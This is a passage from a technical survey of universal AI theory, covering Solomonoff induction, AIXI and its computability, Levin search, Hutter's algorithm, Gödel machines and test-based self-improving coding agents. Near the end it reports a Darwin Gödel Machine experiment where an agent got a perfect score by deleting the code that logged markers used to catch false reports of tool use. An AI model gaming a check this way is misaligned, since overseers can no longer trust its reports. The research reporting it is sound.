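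Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem has a time-limited version that does not involve an undecidable problem. For any number of steps T, consider a program that runs A to predict whether the program itself will stop within T steps. The program stops at once if A outputs "no" and loops forever otherwise. If A is accurate, the program does not stop within T steps, because it could do so only after A had wrongly output "no". This proof takes a few lines however large T is, but Panigrahy and Sharan show that A cannot correctly output "no" until it has run for almost T steps.

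If T is 10^100, A will never have time to give this answer, but a person who trusts A can reach it in a minute. The axiom "PA is consistent" shortened proofs in the same way, by replacing a calculation too long to carry out with a premise. The person's conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption that A is accurate, and testing A on many ordinary questions would not prove it is accurate on this one.

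## What AIXI and other universal predictors cannot do

Turing's halting argument also applies to predictors, since anyone who has a predictor's code can write a program that does the opposite of what it predicts. This limits even universal agents, idealised agents meant to do well in every computable environment. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. It combines Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction, with a rule for choosing actions. AIXI has unlimited time and memory, and some researchers use it as a standard that real systems might approach.

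### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff published his method in 1964. It predicts the next bit of a sequence from all the programs that could have produced the bits so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. Take a universal machine, which can run any program, and let fair coin tosses supply its program bit by bit. The probability that its output begins with a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

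The sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. The probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Suppose there were only three programs. The first is 3 bits long and prints 1 forever, the second is 5 bits long and alternates 1 and 0 forever, and the third is 8 bits long and prints three 1s followed by 0s forever. After 111, the alternating program no longer fits the data. The other two have weights of 1/8 and 1/256, so the probability that the next bit is 1 is 32/33, or about 97 per cent.

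With all programs included, the method learns quickly. Suppose a program of k bits generates the sequence. M starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^(−k), the amount that program always contributes. If we always predict the likelier bit, then whenever we are wrong the true bit had a probability of at most one half, so M at least halves. This can happen at most k times, so a sequence from a 300-bit program causes at most 300 errors, however long the sequence is. For sequences with random elements, *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a bound of E + O(√E) errors, where E is the number made by a predictor that knows the true probabilities.

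### From prediction to action

AIXI acts in steps. At each step it chooses an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. An environment ν gives the probability of any series of percepts, given the agent's actions. AIXI averages over all the environments that programs can describe:

ξ(e1…em ‖ a1…am) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e1…em ‖ a1…am)

Here w(ν) is the weight of ν before any evidence, usually 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes ν. If the agent's lifetime is m steps, its first action is the a1 that achieves the maximum in

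max(a1) Σ(e1) max(a2) Σ(e2) … max(am) Σ(em) (r1 + … + rm) × ξ(e1…em ‖ a1…am)

Each max selects the best available action, and each Σ sums over the possible percepts. The agent chooses later actions in the same way, with the history so far filled in. For an unlimited lifetime, a discount gives later rewards less weight so that the total stays finite.

According to Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) in *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent may do better in a particular environment. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of those it never tries.

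### How far AIXI is from computable

We can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding a program's weight whenever its output begins with x. The total only rises as it approaches M(x). A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can rise and fall before it settles. Leike and Hutter call a quantity limit computable if some program's estimates converge to it, even if we can't compute how close they are at any given step. Logical inductors have the same weakness, since nobody can calculate a day by which their prices will be accurate.

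No program can compute AIXI itself. Suppose one could. We could then build an environment that runs this program, gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what the program would do, and gives reward 1 forever once the agent does anything else. This environment is computable, so AIXI starts by giving it some positive weight w, and the weight never falls below w because the environment's predictions are always correct. AIXI should therefore expect at least w from doing something else. But it receives no reward for carrying on, so its expected reward from carrying on eventually falls below w. It should then switch, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

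Leike and Hutter measure how far a quantity is from being computable with halting oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions no program can. A level-1 oracle determines whether any given ordinary program halts. A level-2 oracle does the same for programs that can consult a level-1 oracle, and so on. Limit-computable quantities need at most level 1. The table gives the levels that suffice for an agent with an unlimited lifetime.

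| Agent | Exactly optimal actions | Actions within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true environment | 1 | 0 (computable) |
| AIXI, counting all rewards | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI, original definition | 3 | 2 |

Exactly optimal actions are hard to compute because of ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, ever better estimates may never show that they are equal. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best avoids this problem.

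A second problem with the original definition is that it counts rewards only in futures that never end. An agent following it would choose a reward of 0.01 followed by nothing forever over a reward of 1 after which the world ends. Counting all rewards corrects this and makes near-optimal actions limit-computable. Leike and Hutter think any ideal for a perfect agent should be at least that close to computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical work.

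No program can always identify a near-optimal action for AIXI in finite time. For some choices of universal machine, AIXI must sometimes choose between a sure reward of 1/2 per step and an action that gives 1 per step if a certain program halts but otherwise ends the world. A program that could always make this choice near-optimally would solve the halting problem.

### Legg's theorems on computable predictors

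Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no simple computable predictor can do nearly as well as Solomonoff induction. He allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a predictor as having learned a sequence if all its predictions are right from some point on. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length of its shortest program.

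Consider a predictor that guesses whichever bit has appeared more often so far, or 0 if tied. We build a sequence by making each bit the opposite of its guess.

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The result is 101010 and so on, which is easy to continue, but the predictor gets every bit wrong. We could improve the predictor by adding a rule: if the last four bits alternate, predict that the alternation will continue. The same construction then produces 101001 repeated forever, and the improved predictor also gets every bit wrong.

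This works for any computable predictor p. The program that generates the sequence consists of p and a few fixed instructions for flipping its guesses, so the sequence is at most c bits more complex than p, for some constant c. Randomizing its guesses doesn't help the predictor much. The generator can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess each bit and choose the less likely one, so the predictor does no better than chance.

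Suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It never learns the sequence built against it, which must therefore have complexity above n. Since that sequence is at most c bits more complex than p, the complexity of p must be above n − c. So a predictor that learns all sequences up to a high complexity must be highly complex itself.

Legg also showed that predictors of roughly this complexity exist. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that print infinite sequences. The predictor stores h, which takes about n bits. After seeing k bits, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then picks one whose first k bits match the sequence so far and predicts that program's next bit. For large enough k, only the h programs that never stop printing reach k + 1 bits, so the program that generates the sequence is among them.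 But no program can calculate h for every n. If one could, a short program could build all of these predictors, and we have just seen that they cannot be simple.

His last theorem concerns proof. For any formal system, there is a number m such that for every n above m, the system cannot prove of any predictor that it learns all sequences of complexity up to n. To see why, fix a sound system and write a program that searches its proofs for a statement of this kind about n and prints the predictor that the statement names. This program needs a description of the system, some instructions for searching, and the number n, which takes only about log n bits. If the search succeeded, the predictor it printed would have complexity of at most a constant plus about log n. But such a predictor must have complexity of about n, which is impossible once n is large. (Legg states the theorem for consistent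 systems. Consistency is enough if the system can also prove the limit on complexity, because it would then contradict itself.)

Legg estimates that m is around 1,000 bits, or about two lines of ordinary text, for reasonable choices of formal system and machine. When n is larger than m, someone could have a predictor this powerful and be unable to prove it. More time would not help, because the limit comes from incompleteness. A new axiom could state that a particular predictor is powerful enough, but it would take about n bits to write down, and its author would need some other reason to believe it.

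These theorems depend on sequences that take an extremely long time to compute. Legg describes a simple predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. After seeing n bits, it runs all programs of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and uses the first one whose output matches those bits to predict the next. It is impractical because after 100 bits each prediction would take about 6×10^60 steps. But for a predictor that someone can run, the sequence built against it takes only slightly longer to compute than the predictions do. Natural processes are unlikely to produce such a sequence by chance, but an opponent with a copy of the predictor could.

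A bounded version of Solomonoff induction may be possible if it is feasible to estimate time-bounded complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a time limit. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows how to predict sequences efficiently under this assumption, which is unproved and which most cryptographers hope is false. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass showed in 2020 that one-way functions, on which modern encryption depends, exist if and only if a version of this estimation problem is hard on average.

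### The choice of universal machine

The weights in Solomonoff induction and AIXI depend on the universal machine used to measure program length. The choice of machine makes little difference for prediction. If one machine can run another's programs after reading a 100-bit translator, switching machines adds at most about 100 errors. Hutter and his followers could therefore treat the choice as a detail.

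For AIXI, it can change everything. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, start from any computable policy π, such as "do nothing". They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. They then choose a machine whose mixture is

ξ′ = (1/2)ν + (ε/2)ξ

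They call this the dogmatic prior. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so no evidence can shift their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the agent gives ν a probability of 99 per cent and expects a reward of at most 0.0099 from deviating. It will therefore follow π as long as π earns an average reward of even 0.02.

Suppose the task is to predict bits, and π gets only one in three right. AIXI with this prior does no better, although tossing a coin would get half right. Its beliefs about the rewards of its own policy are accurate, but it never tries the actions that would show its pessimistic expectations to be wrong.

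Such machines are hard to exclude as unnatural. When ε is 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run programs written for the original one, so a rule requiring easy translation in this direction would allow it. A rule requiring easy translation in the other direction would exclude machines built around complicated policies, but not one built around a simple policy such as "do nothing". Either rule also needs an original machine to compare with. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by comparing how easily universal machines simulate one another, and proved that his method does not single one out. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, contrasts the hope that Solomonoff's prior solves the problem of induction with the view that no prior, and no method of learning, is universal.

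Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of universal Turing machine. Hutter and Legg had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward in the mixture ξ, which makes AIXI the most intelligent agent by definition. But with a suitable machine, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI built with one machine can also score close to the minimum when the test uses another.

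Extra exploration can overcome a bad prior. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, studies Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. He proved that the agent's expected reward approaches that of the best policy, whatever positive weights it starts with. But this comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent in a trap it can't escape counts as optimal if it does as well as possible there. To prove a limit on the total loss, Leike has to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, and the agent can't safely test that assumption by making mistakes.

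### Is the true environment among the hypotheses?

The guarantees also assume that the mixture includes AIXI's true environment. Leike and Hutter consider this a weak assumption because the mixture is so large. Genewein and colleagues base it on the widely accepted conjecture that a computer could simulate every physical process, and mention Roger Penrose's dissenting view that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can simulate.

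Some of the hypotheses are also incomplete, because they are programs that stop producing output. No algorithm can filter out all such programs, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) discusses what the missing probability could mean. It might be the chance that the agent dies, or it might show only that some hypotheses make no further predictions.

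Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions, in which each reward counts half as much as the one before. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, the predicted probabilities of what happens next add up to only 1/2. If the missing half is the chance of death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, compared with 1 for action 1. If we ignore the missing half and scale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, always choosing action 2 is worth 2. The agent's choice therefore depends on an interpretation that no observation has confirmed, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death.

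### Agents that are part of their world

A computable environment cannot contain AIXI, because AIXI is not computable. This rules out worlds where AIXI runs on a physical machine and worlds that contain a second AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. AIXI assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy, so it cannot represent damage to its own hardware.

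The obvious repair is to let Solomonoff induction predict the whole history, including the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. They show that its predictions can fail even in a trivial environment where each percept repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole sequence of correct percepts tends to 0. This happens because its predictions at each step can add up to less than 1. If they are rescaled to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment, but nobody knows whether it also learns random ones.

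The failure may never occur in practice, because joint AIXI might never choose the actions used in the proof. An adversary chooses those actions, and they follow no computable pattern. Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case because the agent's actions come from a process outside its hypotheses, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about them.

A more thorough repair enlarges the set of hypotheses until it includes the agent. Adding the agent as one more hypothesis is not enough, because this changes the agent's predictions and hence its behaviour, and the new behaviour may again be missing from the set. Game theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided it by using reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this machine output 1 with probability above p?", even about machines that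 consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether the machine will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time. The oracle may answer randomly in that case, so there is no contradiction. A version of AIXI that uses the oracle can have hypotheses about worlds that contain agents like itself.

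Leike's thesis contains a limit-computable oracle of this kind, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends it to outputs from any finite alphabet. The ideal reasoner that includes itself among its hypotheses is therefore closer to computable than exact AIXI. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that a predictor with such an oracle can compete with models that predict only some parts of a sequence, such as every second bit. The proof fills the gaps in such a model with the predictor's own probabilities, which works only because the enlarged set of hypotheses contains the resulting model.

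*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose hypotheses are about whole universes that include the agent, so it predicts its own actions along with its percepts. Instead of a reflective oracle, the paper constructs a Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can consistently model universes in which other agents use the same predictor. If the true universe has positive weight, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, even while other agents are learning about that agent.

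Predicting its own actions also changes what the agent does. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it cooperates because it treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose. Critch's programs reached the same result by searching for a proof. Many decision theorists would object that the agent's choice has no effect on the copy's, so the agent would still do better by defecting.

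These repairs bring the agent into its own set of hypotheses, but they do not make it bounded. Wyeth and Hutter regard the version of AIXI with reflective oracles as an excellent approach, but they see its unlimited computation as a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. An agent that can already do any calculation has little reason to build a faster successor, but for a bounded agent, whether to build one may be the most important decision it makes. The repairs also keep the assumption that the true universe has positive weight, now for a larger set of universes.

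### AIXI as an upper bound

Legg and Hutter, who proved several of these negative results, still defend AIXI as a description of the limit of machine intelligence. With Genewein and colleagues, they argue that extrapolating from current systems may mislead us about much more intelligent ones, so it helps to reason from the theoretical limit as well. AIXI assumes far less about its environment than most theories of learning, which often assume that the environment's rules stay the same or that only the current state matters to what happens next. It also shows how much an agent could learn from a given amount of data if computation were unlimited.

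Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits on what an engine can do but does not explain how to build one. They also see a possible link to practice, since training a large model to predict text can be viewed as a bounded approximation of universal prediction, and several variants of AIXI rely mostly on the predictor. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), for instance, describes an agent that predicts its total reward over the next several steps without first modelling the environment.

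AIXI's upper bound on performance holds only on average and for a chosen universal machine, so a simpler agent may still do better in our world. Computable agents can also come arbitrarily close to this bound. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, the first ten steps account for more than 99.9 per cent of the total weight. With two possible percepts per step, a table of 1,023 entries can store what AIXI would do in every situation over those ten steps. Such a table exists for any number of steps, but no single program can produce them all, because that program would compute AIXI.

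Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out that Legg and Hutter's measure ignores how much computation an agent uses. For a bounded reasoner, this is the more important omission. He gives the example of a procedure that searches for the one string of n bits that passes a test. Given the first j bits, it needs up to 2^(n−j) tries. If n is 300, a 260-bit hint reduces the search from about 2×10^90 tries to about 10^12, which a computer could manage, yet AIXI would do equally well with or without the hint. Sunehag proposes comparing systems by how well they perform with each amount of computation, with a fixed limit on the information they receive. Hutter's own bounded agent, AIXItl, limits computation but relies on proofs to decide which programs to accept.

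## Problem solvers that act only on what they can prove

AIXItl follows a program only after proving something about the program's expected reward. It builds on a simpler method that Leonid Levin published in 1973, which tries out programs and needs no proofs because it can check their answers.

### Levin search

Levin search works for problems whose solutions a machine can check quickly, such as finding a factor of a large number. It runs all possible programs in parallel and checks their outputs until one is a solution. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2^(−l) of the running time. These fractions add up to at most 1 because the programs are encoded so that none is the beginning of another. If some program of l bits can find and check a solution in t steps, Levin search needs at most 2^l × t steps.

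*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version of Levin search for a computer that runs one program at a time. It works in rounds with a limit of T steps, and T doubles after each round. In each round, a program of l bits runs for T × 2^(−l) steps, which keeps the round within its limit, and all the rounds so far take less than 2T steps. If the successful program has l bits and needs t steps, it finishes in the first round where T is at least 2^l × t. That T is less than 2 × 2^l × t, so the whole search takes less than 4 × 2^l × t steps.

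The factor 2^l is the same for every input, so it does not affect how the running time grows. If P = NP, Levin search already finds solutions to 3-SAT problems in polynomial time, although nobody knows which program would find them. If a problem has no solution, the search never stops. In practice, the factor makes the search far too slow. If the program has 100 bits and needs a million steps, the search may take 10^36 steps, or 40 billion years on a machine that performs 10^18 steps per second.

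In 1985 Ray Solomonoff suggested reducing the factor by storing the solutions to earlier problems. A new program can then use an old one through a short reference, and each bit this cuts from its length halves the search time.

### Hutter's algorithm

Levin search is little help when checking an answer takes about as long as finding it. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, therefore replaced checks of answers with proofs about programs. His algorithm starts with a program p* that gives the right answers, perhaps very slowly. On an input x, it runs three processes side by side:

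- Process A gets 10 per cent of the time and goes through all the proofs of a formal system, shortest first. Some of them prove that a program p always gives the same output as p* and never takes more than t_p(x) steps. Process A adds each such p to a list, along with its time bound t_p.
- Process B also gets 10 per cent. It calculates the listed time bounds for the current input and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
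- Process C gets 80 per cent. It runs the best program so far for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting again each time with whichever program is best by then. The first program to finish supplies the answer.

Let p be any program that the formal system can prove correct, with a time bound t_p that it can also prove. Hutter showed that his algorithm takes at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × time_{t_p}(x) + c_p

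steps, where time_{t_p}(x) is the time needed to calculate the bound t_p(x), and the constants d_p and c_p do not depend on x. Nobody has to know p in advance.

The factor of 5 comes from process C's repeated restarts and its 80 per cent share of the computing time. The first run long enough for p to finish has at most 2 × t_p(x) steps. All the runs up to and including that one add up to less than twice that, or 4 × t_p(x). At 80 per cent of the computing time, these runs take less than 5 × t_p(x) in total.

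The middle term is the time spent calculating the time bound. Process B gives each program a share of its time that halves with every bit of the program and its bound, so d_p is 40 × 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)), where l is again length in bits. A simple bound such as n^3 is so quick to calculate that this term soon becomes negligible as the input grows. If nobody can prove a bound that is quick to calculate, the algorithm can get one by running p and counting the steps, but then it is slower than p by a factor of 5 + d_p.

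The last term, c_p, is the time needed to find the proof. Suppose the shortest proof about p has L bits. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) strings of at most L bits, and process A may have to check nearly all of them. Each check takes up to about L^2 steps, because process A may have to search the rest of the proof for the lines that each line follows from. Process A gets a tenth of the computing time, so the search takes 10 times as long. When p reaches the list, process C may be in the middle of a long run of a slower program, which multiplies the time by at most another 4. So c_p is about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L^2, up to a constant factor.

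For a proof of 1,000 bits, this is about 9×10^308 steps. A thousand bits can encode only about 200 symbols from a 30-symbol alphabet, and few proofs that a program is correct and fast are that short. Someone who uses the algorithm repeatedly has to perform these steps only once, because process A does not depend on the input and they can save its list.

Chedid proposes a variation that he says needs only about L^2 × t_p(x) steps, with no large additive constant. But his calculation assumes that the search stops within t_p(x) steps, and his algorithm can't write down a proof of L bits until its budget exceeds 2^L. The bound therefore holds only for inputs on which p takes at least 2^L steps.

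Hutter suggests that better theorem provers could replace the enumeration of all proofs and reduce the constants. The AI models that proved hundreds of open problems in 2026 show how much guided search can help. A guided prover has no worst-case guarantee, but process A could spend half of its time running one and the other half continuing the enumeration. That would at most double c_p.

### Multiplying matrices

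Hutter illustrates his theorem with multiplying two n × n matrices. The schoolbook method takes n^2 × (2n − 1) steps, or about 2n^3. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 steps. Hutter noted in 2002 that nobody knew whether a method with about n^2 log n steps existed, but that if one did, with suitable proofs, his algorithm would match it to within a factor of 5 on large matrices.

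No such method exists, because the best possible exponent is 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI published a method with roughly n^2.25 steps in October 2026, and that outside researchers have since proved the result again. In November the company added an AI-generated proof that no method can have a smaller exponent, with the exponent formalized in Lean. If the formal system in Hutter's algorithm can prove that a method of this kind is correct and fast, the algorithm has had the best possible exponent since 2002, more than twenty years before anyone knew that exponent.

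This would not have helped anyone multiply matrices. Even if the proof were only 1,000 bits long, searching for it would take longer than the schoolbook method until the matrices had about 10^103 rows. On any matrices that fit in a computer, Hutter's algorithm would in effect run the program it started with, up to five times more slowly.

### Faster programs without proofs

Manuel Blum proved in 1967, in his speed-up theorem, that some problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem in T steps, another takes only about log T steps on all but finitely many inputs. That program can be improved on in the same way, and so on without end. This seems to contradict Hutter's theorem, since his algorithm also solves such problems, and some other program must therefore be far faster than it.

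Hutter's theorem does not contradict Blum's speed-up theorem because it covers only programs that the formal system can prove correct and fast. Blum's faster programs exist, but no algorithm can produce the whole series of them. Hutter also shows that, for programs with proofs, a fast program need not be long. If his algorithm starts with the shortest program that provably solves the problem, the resulting program is only a fixed number of bits longer than that one, and its running time obeys the same kind of bound.

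The formal system also cannot prove Hutter's algorithm correct, as Peter van Emde Boas pointed out. An inconsistent system would prove every program correct, so the algorithm might run a faulty one and print a wrong answer. If the system could prove that this never happens, it could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Anyone who relies on the algorithm's answers therefore needs some other reason to trust the system.

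### AIXItl and the Gödel prior

AIXItl uses proofs to choose actions. It limits each program's length to l and its computation time per step to t. An agent can't test every program and keep the best, because a single trial could take its whole lifetime. Each program therefore outputs an action and an estimate of its expected future reward.

In a setup phase, AIXItl checks all proofs up to some length. It keeps a program only if one of them shows that the program's claims never exceed its true expected reward, whatever has happened before. At each later step AIXItl runs all the programs it has kept and takes the action of the one with the highest claim. Here is an example with four programs:

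| Program | True expected reward | Claim | Proof that claims are never too high | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | short | kept and followed |
| B | 6 | 9 | none | rejected |
| C | 9 | 9 | too long to check | rejected |
| D | 7 | 0 | short | kept but not followed |

AIXItl follows A, although C would do better. Schmidhuber (2003) estimates in *Gödel Machines* that setup takes time of about L × 2^L for proofs of up to L bits, and that each step takes about t × 2^l.

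Leike showed that an unlucky choice of universal machine can also leave AIXItl with no policy to follow. Under one such choice, which he calls the Gödel prior, AIXItl never verifies any policy. This can happen if the universal machine searches for a contradiction in the formal system, faster than any program within AIXItl's limits could, and stops all rewards once it finds one. If the system is consistent, the search never succeeds and the rewards don't change. But a proof that some program can always expect a reward above 0 would also prove that the system is consistent, so AIXItl will never find such a proof.

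Leike proposes approximating AIXI without proofs, which is possible because AIXI's near-optimal actions are limit computable if it counts all rewards. The agent keeps improving its estimates of what each action is worth and takes the action that looks best when it has to decide. The Gödel prior does not harm this agent because the agent uses no formal system. However, its estimates are of unknown accuracy, whereas AIXItl has a proven lower bound on the value of its actions.

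### The Gödel machine

Hutter's algorithms spend most of their time on proof search and have no way to speed it up. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite all of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts by running an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a proof searcher. The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now leads to higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is. Utility could be, for example, the total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

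If the machine leaves its software unchanged, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. Suppose one rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110 but delete the proof searcher, which would otherwise soon find a rewrite to raise the expected reward to 150. Waiting therefore gives an expected reward of nearly 150, so the machine cannot correctly prove that it should make the first rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal.

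The proof need not calculate either utility exactly. For instance, it may be easy to show that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

The machine can prove such things only from axioms that describe its situation:

- how its hardware gets from one state to the next
- which events bring rewards and which actions have costs
- what its designers know about the environment, such as a set of possible probability distributions
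- the usual rules of arithmetic and probability
- what its memory contains at the start, including its own software
- the utility function

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can read part of its memory and add the contents to a proof as a theorem, without deriving them. Its axioms about hardware and environment do not follow from logic, so they could be false. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. For example, if the axioms describe the wrong hardware, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber grants that real hardware makes errors, and that a realistic machine could prove only that its statements hold with a certain probability.

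He also concedes that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or it lacks the time or memory. For some environments and utility functions, it can never prove that any rewrite is useful. Löb's theorem causes another problem when the case for a rewrite depends on the truth of everything the new proof searcher will prove.

Schmidhuber replies that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, humans cannot do much either. But programmers regularly adopt changes because they did well in tests, without proof that they are improvements.

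### Tests in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial, so they use tests instead. Their system consists of coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit code. An agent produces a new version of itself by editing its own code, but the language model stays the same. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. Any agent in the archive can be the parent of the next version, though agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen.

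After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in existing software, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that accepts only immediate improvements would have rejected them.

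Zhang and colleagues replace the proof with what they call a key assumption, that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is also better at improving itself. They argue that this holds because editing one's own code is a coding task. A Gödel machine does not need this assumption, because its proof covers everything that follows from a rewrite, including later rewrites.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this premise by comparing the scores that guide the search with the best scores that each agent's descendants later achieved. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for a similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). An agent's own score therefore only weakly predicts what its descendants will achieve.

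Wang and colleagues' own system judges an agent by the combined results of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose each agent attempts 60 tasks. Agent X solves 30 and its only child solves 20, while agent Y solves 24 and its only child solves 33. Y has the better combined record, 57 of 120 against 50 of 120, although X itself scored higher. This measure had a correlation of 0.778 with the later results. Wang and colleagues also prove that perfect knowledge of how well an agent's descendants will turn out would be enough to implement a Gödel machine. However, the theorem assumes that proofs require no computation, and the computation they require is the main obstacle to building a Gödel machine.

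*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent more evidence before it edits its code, such as its failures on several tasks or another agent's attempt at the same task. The table lists the scores of these systems, with SICA's taken from *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). The systems used different language models and sets of tasks, so the rows show how much each one improved but not which is best.

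| System | Tasks | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | part of SWE-bench | 17% | 53% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | part of SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | all of Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 60 from SWE-bench | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | all 500 of SWE-bench Verified | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 60 from SWE-bench | 68.3% | 78.3% |
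| Mendel Gödel Machine | 60 from Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.2% |

Higher scores do not always carry over to other tasks. When Liu and colleagues ran the Huxley-Gödel Machine on Polyglot, its score rose from 50.8 to 77.9 per cent. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the resulting agent solved 13.3 per cent of the tasks, down from 16.7 per cent for the original agent. A drop that small could be chance, but the results showed no sign of the large gain on Polyglot. The agent from Liu and colleagues' own system did improve on SWE-bench Pro, to 26.7 per cent.

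A score can also rise without any real improvement. In one experiment, Zhang, Hu and their colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop agents from reporting results from tools they had never used. The test looked for markers in an agent's output. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, so the test could no longer detect false reports. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the test's code from the agents, and it happened more often when the code was visible.

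The premise is harder to defend outside programming. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, point out that an agent that gets better at writing poetry need not get better at editing its own code. They therefore let the system also rewrite the procedure that produces new versions. Procedures that it developed for reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots also helped it produce better agents for grading mathematics. In the main experiments, though, they kept the tests and the rule for choosing parents fixed. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes briefly, evolves a reviewer together with the coding agent, so its results also depend on the reviewer's judgement.

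### Statistical guarantees

Test results are also subject to chance, and a system that tries many changes will sooner or later adopt one that passed by luck. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits this risk over the system's whole life. If the total risk is set at 5 per cent, the kth proposal to reach a final test is allowed a risk of 5/(k(k + 1)) per cent. This is 2.5 per cent for the first proposal, 0.83 for the second and 0.42 for the third. The sum never exceeds 5 per cent, so the chance that the system ever adopts a change that is not an improvement is at most 5 per cent.

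Suppose a new version solves ten tasks that the old one fails, and fails two that the old one solves. If the two versions were equally good, the probability of a result at least this favourable would be 79/4,096, or about 1.9 per cent. That is low enough to accept the change if it is the first proposal, but not if it is the second.

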